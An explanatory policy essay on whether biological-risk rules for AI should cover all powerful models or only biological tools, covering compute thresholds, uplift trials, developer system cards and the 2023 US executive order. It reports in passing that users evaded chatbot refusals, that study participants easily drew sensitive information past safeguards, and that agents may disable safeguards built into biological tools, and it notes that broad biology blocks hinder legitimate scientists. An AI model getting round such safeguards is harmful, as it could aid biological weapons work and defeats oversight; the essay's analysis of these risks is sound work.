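# Should biological-risk rules cover all AI models or only defined categories?

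## The choice between broad and narrow rules

Biological-risk rules for artificial intelligence are the laws, funding conditions and contract terms that governments use to try to lower the chance that an AI model helps someone cause a biological catastrophe, such as a deliberate epidemic. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have been writing such rules since about 2023, and they disagree about how much the rules should cover. A broad rule covers powerful AI models regardless of the field they are used in, and names biological harm as one of several risks. A narrow rule covers one field, one kind of model, product or supplier, or only those who take federal money. For example, one narrow rule might cover companies that sell custom DNA, and another might cover developers of protein-design models. Governments faced much the same choice earlier when regulating genetic engineering,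 dangerous pathogens and chemicals, and exports of advanced computers.

A broad rule covers a wide range of uses, but it does not necessarily affect many people. A law covering every model above a very high threshold may bind only a handful of companies, because few can afford to train such models. A law on DNA orders is narrow, but it affects every laboratory that buys DNA.

### Two kinds of model

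A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks. Familiar examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn mostly from text and computer code. In training, such a model repeatedly predicts missing words, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that this training does not tie the model to a particular job. The same model can draft a contract, debug a program and answer questions about virology, and its developer cannot list in advance everything users will do with it.

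A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data and predicts or designs biological molecules. The data may be the order of the building blocks in DNA, RNA or proteins (sequences) or the three-dimensional shapes of molecules (structures). *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, gives as examples Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure and interactions of molecules, and xTrimoPGLM, a large model that performs well across a range of biological tasks. The output is typically a sequence, a shape or a score, without an explanation. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Halstead judged that scientific novices were unlikely to use such tools successfully because they would need to know both biology and programming.

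Biological models also generally need about 100 times less computation to train than general-purpose ones, according to earlier work cited in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), so many more groups can build them. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. Halstead adds that most of the leading tools are free for anyone to download and modify. A user who can modify a model can usually remove its safeguards.

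The distinction between language models and biological models matters to lawmakers because the two may add to danger in different ways. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argued that language models may mainly lower barriers, by giving people without training the information and laboratory help that earlier weapons programmes lacked. According to Halstead, some biological models could instead advance the science and make worse attacks possible for people who already have the skill. The way to test these claims is through studies of uplift, which measure how much better a person performs with a tool than without it.

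The two kinds of model can also work together. Halstead described a general-purpose model that takes a request in plain language, picks a biological tool, runs it and translates the result back. He thought such combinations were too immature at the time to empower a novice. The 2026 review lists agentic systems, which carry out chains of steps with little supervision, among the current forms of biological AI. A legal definition that depends on a clear distinction between the two kinds of model will be hard to apply to such systems.

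### From an idea to physical harm

No model causes an epidemic by itself. A person who wants to cause one needs knowledge of what to attempt, a design or a choice of agent, physical material, laboratory work to make that material functional, and a means of release. Laws can target several of these steps. Rules on models, such as tests before release or limits on what they will answer, affect knowledge and design. Rules on data affect the same steps, but apply before the model is trained; some developers already leave sensitive biological data out of training. Synthesis screening, in which sellers of custom DNA and RNA check each order and the customer's identity, applies when a digital design becomes physical material. Licences and inspections apply to laboratories, and identity and credential checks apply to people seeking access to a model or a restricted sample.

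A rule at one point between a model and the harm can make up for a gap at another, so a law on models should be judged together with the other safeguards. Wang and colleagues want regulators to look at the whole "risk chain" for a given use and strengthen whichever existing constraints limit the harm, instead of concentrating on the AI system. Screening also works against attackers who don't use AI models. Halstead recommends mandatory screening partly because he finds the risk of a biological attack concerning even without AI, though he expects that screening methods will have to improve as design models do.

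### What a rule of scope has to settle

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, distinguishes what a regulation covers from whom it binds, and argues that the term "artificial intelligence" is a poor way to define what it covers. The term includes both game-playing programs and systems that diagnose eye disease, whose risks have little in common. He recommends that lawmakers start with the risk they want to reduce and define the scope by its causes: how developers build a system, what people use it for, what it can do, or a combination of these.

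A rule on biological risk might cover models, datasets, DNA orders or laboratory work. It also needs a trigger for the duties it imposes. The trigger is often a threshold, which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, define as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value. The quantity may be the computation used in training, a score on a test of dangerous capability, the amount of biological data in the training set, or the developer's revenue. Other triggers are closer to a yes or no, such as whether someone puts the model to a particular use or whether a laboratory takes public money.

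These triggers become known at different times, which limits the duties a law can attach to them. A developer can estimate computation before training starts, but can test capability only once a model exists and learns about use only after release. A law therefore cannot use capability scores to decide which models must be protected from theft during training. Bommasani and colleagues also ask how hard a quantity is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. They are sceptical of measures of company size. A size test could miss a small Chinese developer such as DeepSeek, which has produced highly influential models, and could cover a large firm from another industry that is only trying out AI.

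Their default advice is to pick the trigger that matches the law's purpose, which for the misuse of dangerous capabilities points to capability tests. That advice is harder to apply to biological models. A test of a chatbot mostly checks whether it can pass on dangerous knowledge that experts already have. Testing a design model the same way might mean producing new dangerous knowledge, and confirming the result could require hazardous experiments. Halstead therefore suggests that governments begin by reviewing the published literature on existing tools. That is safer, but it seems a weak basis for a rule that must apply before a model is released, since the literature lags behind the models.

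A rule must also specify who has to comply with it. This could be the company that trained the model, another company that adapted it, a DNA seller, a university or an individual researcher. With general-purpose models, there are often several firms between the original developer and the final user, and each can plausibly claim that another was better placed to prevent the harm.

Finally, a rule's reach depends on its legal channel. A statute can bind everyone within a jurisdiction who meets its conditions, while a funding condition binds only those who accept the money, and a purchase contract only those who sell to the government. Halstead describes a funding condition from the period of the 2023 US executive order on AI, since rescinded. Federal research agencies were to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screened orders. The condition did not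 cover research paid for by companies or private foundations, but a statute with the same requirement could have covered it.

Heim and Koessler add that the cruder the measure that triggers a requirement, the lighter and more reversible the requirement should be. A rough measure may justify asking a company to notify a regulator and run tests, but costly restrictions should wait for better evidence about the particular model.

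### Training compute, with an example

The most common trigger in AI law so far is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. People often write it as FLOP, for floating-point operations. This total differs from a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second.

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose models, gives an approximation for a common type of large language model:

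training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The model first processes the token forwards to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

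Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens would take about 1.1 × 10^24 operations (6 × parameters × tokens, or 6 × 10^11 × 1.8 × 10^12). That is about eleven times the threshold of 10^23 that the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives as part of an indicative test for whether a model is general-purpose. It is about a ninth of 10^25, the level that triggers a presumption of "systemic risk" under the EU AI Act, and about a hundredth of 10^26, the usual figure in US laws and bills on frontier models. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, which here gives a range of roughly 0.8 to 1.4 × 10^24. An error of that size would not change which thresholds the model exceeds.

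A model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters is trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes 7.5 × 10^22 floating-point operations. In another, a model with 600 million parameters is trained on 36 trillion tokens, which takes 1.3 × 10^23, so only the smaller model exceeds 10^23.

Lawmakers also have to decide which operations count. When the Commission assesses systemic risk, it includes fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) but excludes the compute used to train a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to teach a smaller one. Heim and Koessler would have counted only the main training run because, they argued, fine-tuning usually added around 1 per cent. A year later, Bommasani and colleagues found compute harder to count because developers were relying more on parent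 models and machine-generated data, and were shifting computation from training to the moment of use.

The larger problem is that a compute threshold ignores what a model was trained on and what it can do. Schuett calls a definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulation given the law's purpose, and under-inclusive if it omits cases that the law should have covered. Suppose the developer trained the invented model on contracts and court records, and it is useless to anyone planning a biological attack. A biological-risk law with a threshold of 10^23 would be over-inclusive because it would still cover the model. Now suppose the developer used biological sequences and laboratory literature instead, and careful testing finds that the model would give real help to an attacker. A law with a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 would be under-inclusive because it would miss the model.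 Both versions were trained with the same amount of compute, so moving the threshold can only replace one error with the other.

A compute threshold set for general-purpose models could miss comparable biological models. If a biological model needs a hundredth of the compute, the biological counterpart of a general-purpose model trained with 10^26 operations would use only 10^24. One response is to combine compute with the type of training data, setting a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. Heim and Koessler were unsure that this would work. Compute is a useful trigger because language models have tended to become more capable with more of it. When they wrote, there was little evidence of the same pattern in biology, data quality seemed to matter more for specialised tools, and a low threshold would cover many developers. Even for general-purpose models, they would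 use compute only as an "initial filter" to identify models for closer review.

### The case for each approach

The main argument for broad rules is that people can foresee little about how AI might create biological risks. A law that lists types of biological model will omit chatbots that later become able to operate those models, and it gives developers at the edge of a definition a reason to describe their products as something else. A rule for all powerful models leaves fewer such gaps. It can also catch a dangerous use that nobody had thought of when the law passed, provided the required tests are broad enough to detect it. If the rule applies only above a high compute threshold, the cost falls on companies that could afford such a large training run.

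Supporters of narrow rules reply that wide coverage is worth little if the duties are vague. Wang and colleagues argue that rules for general-purpose models are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance", because all uses of such a model share only technical features like size and compute, which are poor guides to any particular harm. A narrow rule can require something specific, such as screening a DNA order. It can also rely on an agency that already understands the field, and Bommasani and colleagues note that regulators may be able to address some AI harms under existing powers. Narrow rules cost less overall and spare models that pose no biological danger. This matters even within biology, where Halstead thinks most tools carry limited risk.

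That reply is more persuasive for some narrow rules than for others. DNA suppliers sell a physical product to identifiable customers, and a regulator can inspect them. Developers of biological models work in many countries, often in academic groups that publish their models, so a strict national rule might push the work abroad or arrive after a model is already public. The choice of rule therefore depends largely on where AI adds most of the danger. If the danger comes mainly from general-purpose models that coach untrained people, a law covering a few large companies could address much of it, at least while those companies control the most capable models. The same law could miss most of the danger, even if fully enforced, if the main source is specialised design models.

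## What the evidence says about which models add biological risk

Biosecurity researchers distinguish between AI that widens access, by helping untrained people cause harm, and AI that raises the ceiling, by helping experts cause worse harm than they could before. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports on a roundtable of more than 50 specialists who used this distinction. Several associated wider access with general-purpose models, and others associated a higher ceiling with specialised biological tools, but the evidence fits these pairings only roughly.

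### Novices in a laboratory

The first uplift studies tested only planning on paper. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed four of them in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. In the earliest, small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack, and the researchers concluded that language models would make dangerous agents widely accessible. But no group did the exercise with only a search engine, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had added. Studies by the research organisation RAND (45 participants) and OpenAI (100 participants) included that comparison, and neither found a statistically significant benefit. Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not fully report its methods or whether the result was significant.

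Someone who can plan an experiment may still be unable to carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

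The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the model group did (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the comparison is very imprecise. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

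Other measures favoured the model group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for significance (P = 0.059). Model users also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, they pooled the tasks and estimated that model assistance multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so there may be no effect or even a small harmful one, but a very large average effect is unlikely.

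Active Site, which ran the trial, concludes in its plain-language account, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". The result doesn't seem to support a much stronger conclusion. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling in the odds of success.

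It is also unclear how well the result applies to a real attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the tasks as one continuous project, so a real attempt would be harder. But they had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A more practised user might have gained more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

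The models are also old by now, and there is some evidence that this matters. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that bad advice from the models accounted for some of the failures. People also commonly explain the low completion rates by a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from doing a thing and is hard to get from text. That explanation fits the fact that both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

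Rodriguez and colleagues looked at a step in which participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a list, which takes analysis at a computer and no manual skill. The original scoring credited 56 people in the model group with a correct choice, because it accepted any request that included the right pieces among others. According to the notebooks, only 33 used the right pieces, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve people completed the task. If 56 people reached the hands-on stage with a workable plan, about one in five of them succeeded, but if only 29 did, about two in five succeeded. The second figure may overstate how well participants in general would do at the bench, since people who choose well at a computer may also have better manual skills. Still, it suggests that manual skill was less of an obstacle than the headline result implied. Rodriguez and colleagues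 add that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and they think a new trial could show greater uplift, though no one appears to have published one.

Biosecurity researchers Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not count on inexperience to stop people. Their argument draws on their own years in laboratories and is useful to weigh against the trial, but it does not measure what AI adds.

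Even a clear gain in laboratory skill would not increase harm proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement about a hypothetical result, but a doubling of a catastrophic risk would be enough to justify a law.

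### Questions and tasks on a computer

Models look much stronger on tests that involve no hands-on laboratory work. The best-known is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 279 questions that virologists wrote and reviewed. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting, exclude explicitly hazardous material, and in 172 cases require interpreting an image. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the leading model in the original study scored 43.8 per cent, while virologists answering within their own specialities scored 22.1 per cent.

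Each question offers several statements, and the respondent has to identify all the correct ones, so partial knowledge earns little, which helps explain the experts' low score. For developers who test only the text questions, the relevant expert score is 21.1 per cent. The larger limitation is that experts wrote the questions in experts' language. As Hong and colleagues point out, a novice may not know what to ask, or may fail to notice that an answer is wrong.

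In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with biology tasks done on a computer ("in silico"). Participants worked through eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, novices with models outperformed experts without them. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

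This result comes from a small group. Ten people without a scientific background answered all the written questions, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds mostly did one programming task each. Everyone knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the questions online. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the participants did not get all the help the models could give.

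The models in this study belonged to roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. This study found a fourfold gain in accuracy, while the laboratory trial found a gain in task success of perhaps 1.4 times. Accuracy and task success are different measures, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of the models' help on screen did not carry over to laboratory work.

Newer models have probably narrowed that gap without closing it. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 149 cases in which scientists had changed a published laboratory procedure to suit a new experiment, and asked nine models to work out the changes, which is routine work for a laboratory scientist. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2 per cent of the available marks, and the other eight earned between 34.1 and 47.1 per cent.

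SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, a policy essay from a biosecurity research group, combines several tests into one index and shows that scores have clearly risen across successive generations of general-purpose models. Some newer models score below their predecessors because their developers have trained or equipped them to refuse risky requests. This complicates using test scores as a legal trigger, since a low score may reflect a safeguard that a determined user could remove. SecureBio also expects dangerous biological capability to emerge gradually, with models giving users increasing help, so there will be no obvious threshold for a statute to adopt.

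### What Anthropic concluded about its 2026 models

Developers publish their own assessments in system cards, which are documents released with a model. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. CB-1 corresponds fairly closely to wider access and CB-2 to a higher ceiling, although both cover chemistry as well as biology.

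Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2, a view it held "with some uncertainty". It reached the same conclusion three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The leading evidence from a randomised trial shows no significant benefit to novices, while Anthropic treats its current models as a real help to people with modest training. These positions are compatible because the trial measured what inexperienced people achieved with models from 2025, and Anthropic is making a precautionary judgement about what much stronger models could do.

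Anthropic assessed its November release, Claude Mythos 5.2, against the second threshold, CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams, including specialists in viruses that infect bacteria, spent up to 16 hours on a research problem with the model's help. Of the 16 participants in the virus scenario, 13 said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

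Mowshowitz agrees with that conclusion but asks what result would have changed it. The complaint is fair because Anthropic designs the tests, interprets them and sets the threshold. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list an updated threshold for novel weapons among the year's changes. One company's finding under its own policy can inform a law, but it would be a poor substitute for a legal standard that applies to every developer.

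The assessments affect what users can do with a model. Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. The generally available one, Fable, blocks most biology research tasks and passes those requests to an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organisations can apply for the less restricted version through a verification programme for the life sciences. Many of the people the blocks inconvenience must be legitimate scientists. Anthropic reports that in early testing version 5.2 triggered about 40 per cent fewer biology blocks than version 5.1. The company can adjust its safeguards this way because users reach the model through its servers.

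### Biological models and their safeguards

The evidence on biological AI models consists mainly of surveys of the tools, demonstrations by trained researchers and attempts to test safeguards. It therefore shows more about what is technically possible than about how much these models help someone who wants to do harm.

In the largest count, assessors counted 1,107 tools and looked more closely at 57 of the most advanced. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 82.5 per cent of those 57 had at least one open-source component, and 61.5 per cent of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. The assessors found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely available it was, which suggests that developers have not generally held back the riskier tools. A separate dataset from the research group Epoch AI covers more than 360 biological models,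 fewer than 3 per cent of which had any safeguard.

Many biological models do things that would be of no use to an attacker and need no safeguard, so that last figure does not mean that 97 per cent of them are dangerous. The 61.5 per cent is more worrying, because it concerns tools that somebody had already examined and flagged.

One of the few safeguards developers have tried is leaving hazardous data out of training. Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion base pairs of DNA from across the living world, but its developers excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers later trained the model further on data from 110 such viruses, which gave it a modest ability to recognise variants of the Covid-19 virus that escape immunity. The experiment shows that someone with the data and skill can partly undo the exclusion if they can modify the model. The exclusion may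 still have been useful, since the extra training took effort and produced only a limited ability. Proposals to control access to the most sensitive data rest on similar reasoning.

In the most advanced work so far, researchers have used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked when the researchers built them. This went considerably beyond designing single proteins. But a later analysis found that the viable designs stayed close to known sequences, and a new sequence is not necessarily harmful. A dangerous human pathogen would need several further properties at once, such as the ability to spread between people. The 2026 review reports no published case of AI designing a new human pathogen that was then confirmed by experiment.

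Peppin and colleagues were more dismissive in 2024, concluding that the danger from biological tools was limited for the time being. They pointed out that structure-prediction models such as AlphaFold learn patterns without capturing much of the underlying physics and chemistry, and that their output often disappoints drug researchers. The bacteriophage work has weakened that conclusion somewhat, since the designs worked outside the computer. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* (2026) cites the same work as a sign that biological models can do a lot without much computation.

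### Should rules concentrate on models built for biology?

Peppin and colleagues recommended focusing on biological tools, and on language models that developers have trained or adapted for relevant biological tasks, "rather than all general purpose AI models". They argued that the controlled studies had found no significant benefit from chatbots, that information is only an early part of what an attacker needs, and that general-purpose models had trouble outperforming specialised ones.

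The second reason still holds, and it supports Peppin and colleagues' other advice, to study the whole chain from an idea to physical harm. Newer evidence has weakened the first and third. The studies behind them tested GPT-4, Claude 3 and other models of that time. Since then, Zhang and colleagues have found a large gain on computer tasks, and Anthropic has placed its models above its own first threshold. The argument was also limited from the start, because Peppin and colleagues found little evidence of danger from either kind of model. Their review therefore could not show that biological models were the more dangerous kind, only that a rule for them would be better targeted. Some of the co-authors worked for Cohere and Mistral AI, which develop general-purpose models and would have to comply with broad rules, though most came from universities and research institutes.

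The opposing view is that both kinds of model matter, because general-purpose models help novices and biological tools help experts. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable suggested firmer refusals in widely used chatbots and stricter oversight of the riskier design tools. They also complained that evidence arrives slowly. One noted that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models created in 2022. A law that waited for a conclusive trial would always regulate models that people had stopped using.

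This view assigns one danger to each kind of model too neatly, because general-purpose models also help experts. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian, puts the number of cases at five and adds that some users found ways around the restrictions after an initial refusal. The intentions behind such work are hard to establish, because legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, says in the Digi24 article that AI amplifies the expertise such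 users already have. According to the article, experts regard that as the more immediate risk.

A law that covered only biological models would have missed all five of these cases, since the scientists were using a chatbot. It would also do little about novices, who mostly cannot operate specialised tools by themselves. So the argument for leaving general-purpose models out of biological-risk rules now looks weak. The argument for leaving biological models out is somewhat stronger. No harm from them has been demonstrated, and rules would be hard to enforce against thousands of researchers who publish their work freely, though neither point shows that the models are safe.

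### Agents that operate biological tools

Regulators may not be able to tell which kind of model is responsible for a given capability, although the debate so far assumes they can. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, an agent built on a general-purpose model can operate biological tools, and the combination may be able to do things that tests of either part alone would not reveal.

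Using a protein-design tool normally means choosing a suitable one, formatting the data, typing commands, writing short programs and interpreting the output. An AI agent can do each of these jobs without knowing any new biology, because the tool already has the biological capability and most people were kept from using it by the difficulty of operating it. Here a specialised model widens access, an effect that the simple pairing attributes to general-purpose models. For a skilled user, the same agent could coordinate several tools and work through many designs quickly, in which case the general-purpose model helps raise the ceiling on what that user can do.

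Halstead thought such combinations were too immature to empower a novice, but they have measurably improved since then. According to the Forum, RAND researchers found in June 2026 that agents could already handle the initial work of selecting and operating several biological tools. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* describes agents that used protein-design tools effectively but not consistently. On another SecureBio test, covered in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, every agent outperformed the median human expert at tasks that included designing DNA fragments and programming laboratory equipment. In one demonstration, a laboratory robot followed an agent's instructions and assembled DNA with the intended sequences. These results don't show a novice completing a dangerous project, but they do mean that the difficulty of using biological tools, which Halstead could treat as a safeguard,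 is becoming a less reliable one.

Agents also complicate rules aimed at the tools themselves. The Forum cites RAND work suggesting that safeguards built into a biological tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them. It also says agents could recreate parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open software, which would make limits on access to the original less effective. This second point is a concern about future capabilities, and the Forum's brief contains no experiments of its own. The Forum's members would be subject to many of the rules under discussion. The Forum also helped fund the trial by Hong and colleagues, but had no authority over its design.

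Agents make a broad rule more useful in one way: a company that hosts a general-purpose model can see when its agents use a biological tool, and can log the activity, ask for further authorisation or stop it. The tool may be free to download and its author may live abroad, beyond the reach of any national rule on biological models, but the agent still runs on the company's servers. The company can't monitor or stop the use if the user runs an open general-purpose model on private hardware, or is an expert who can operate the tool without an agent. Later checks, such as DNA synthesis screening, would still apply in both cases.

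A compute threshold could also miss both models in such a combination. Suppose a small company builds an agent from a general-purpose model trained with 10^25 operations and connects it to a protein-design model trained with 10^22. The general-purpose model falls below the usual American threshold for a frontier model and was not trained mainly on biological data. The protein-design model is a biological model, but it is too small to reach any compute threshold lawmakers are likely to choose. Both could legally go untested, even if together they gave a novice more help than a much larger model that the law covers.

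## The 2023 US executive order: a lower threshold for biological models

The United States has tried a separate, lower compute threshold for biological models. President Joe Biden set it in Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on AI signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required reports to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For a model trained "using primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

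### What developers had to report

The executive order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting information from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". Companies had to describe their training activities and the security around them, and report who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how those weights were protected. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find flaws and dangerous abilities.

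The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, was to write guidance on those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons, and of any tests for a few other dangers, such as the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities. Section 4.2 did not require companies to run any tests before the guidance existed.

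Anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and capacity. This gave the government a way to notice developers of large general-purpose models who had not reported their work, but it was little use for biological models. A cluster at that limit could in theory reach the lower threshold of 10^23 operations in about 17 minutes, so a developer of biological models who was willing to wait a few weeks or months could cross it on a far smaller machine that nobody had to report.

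The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950. As the Commerce Department explained in the Federal Register (2024), the Act lets the President demand information from any person to study whether American industry can support the national defence. Biden could therefore act without waiting for Congress. Section 4.2 let officials collect information but not stop a release or demand a safeguard. Heim and Koessler would probably consider that proportionate, since they think a crude trigger justifies only light duties. The Act keeps the answers confidential unless the President decides that withholding them would harm the national defence, so outsiders cannot tell what the government learned.

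Both thresholds were provisional. They applied only until the Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the defence, energy, foreign-affairs and intelligence chiefs, set technical conditions, which were to be updated regularly. Hopkins (2025), a health security lawyer, recommends roughly this arrangement in her talk *Governance Challenges of Biological AI Models*. She advises lawmakers to put compute figures in regulations rather than statutes, because statutes change slowly.

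The order's definitions fitted biological models less well. A dual-use foundation model had to be trained on broad data, contain "at least tens of billions of parameters", and work across a wide range of contexts. It also had to be good, or easily made good, at tasks that pose a serious risk, such as helping non-experts obtain biological weapons. A large chatbot fits that description, but a protein model learns from one kind of data, may have fewer parameters, and is mostly useful to experts. The interim thresholds nevertheless applied to "any model" above them. The developer of a small protein model that passed the 10^23 threshold could have argued that the model was outside the definition, and officials could have replied that passing the threshold was enough for the rules to apply.

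### What a thousandfold difference assumes

The thousandfold gap makes sense if a biological model trained with 10^23 operations deserves about as much attention as a general-purpose model trained with 10^26. The order did not depend on risk rising in strict proportion to compute, which would mean that each operation spent on biological sequences carried a thousand times the risk of one spent on general training.

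Some gap between the thresholds is reasonable, because most of a general-purpose model's training material has nothing to do with biology. But neither Section 4.2 nor the later Commerce proposal explains why the gap should be a thousandfold. The earlier estimate of a hundredfold difference in compute implied a threshold of 10^24, so the order was ten times stricter.

Commentators at the time gave reasons for concern about biological models but did not explain the choice of threshold. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, warned that people could use design tools to create new pathogens or to evade screening. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee went further, saying that systems trained on biological sequences "will learn for less computational power how to make a bioweapon" and citing the order's lower threshold,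 according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The witness overstated what these models learn, which is to predict or design molecules.

Another possibility is that the drafters set each threshold near the level of the largest existing models in its field, to catch the next generation. This fits the numbers well, since Commerce wrote in 2024 that 10^26 exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and very few biological models had passed 10^23 when Biden signed the order. If so, the thousandfold gap reflects how much computation the two fields were using and implies little about their relative danger.

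A compute threshold relies on more compute producing a more capable model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), an article from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that it generally does. Heim and Koessler doubted this for biology, but Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* reports that protein language models, which treat proteins as a kind of text, have benefited greatly from scale. The largest one it examined beat a smaller model on most benchmark tasks. But those benchmarks measure scientific performance, which may be a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

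Some biosecurity specialists preferred a much higher threshold. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) argued that only a narrow set of advanced biological models warranted oversight. The models it proposed regulating first included those trained with very large amounts of compute, such as 10^26 operations.

### Which models were near the threshold

Epoch AI collected data on nearly a hundred biological sequence models and compared their training compute with the order's thresholds. It named one model above 10^23 operations, xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein language model with 100 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. The formula given earlier puts its training compute at 6 × 10^11 × 10^12, or 6 × 10^23 operations, which agrees with Epoch's estimate and is six times the threshold. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold.

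Researchers at Tsinghua University and BioMap, a Chinese biotechnology company, developed xTrimoPGLM. The 2024 Commerce proposal would have applied to American citizens and residents, entities organised under American law and people located in the United States. So xTrimoPGLM, the one biological model known to exceed the threshold when the order appeared, was probably outside its scope.

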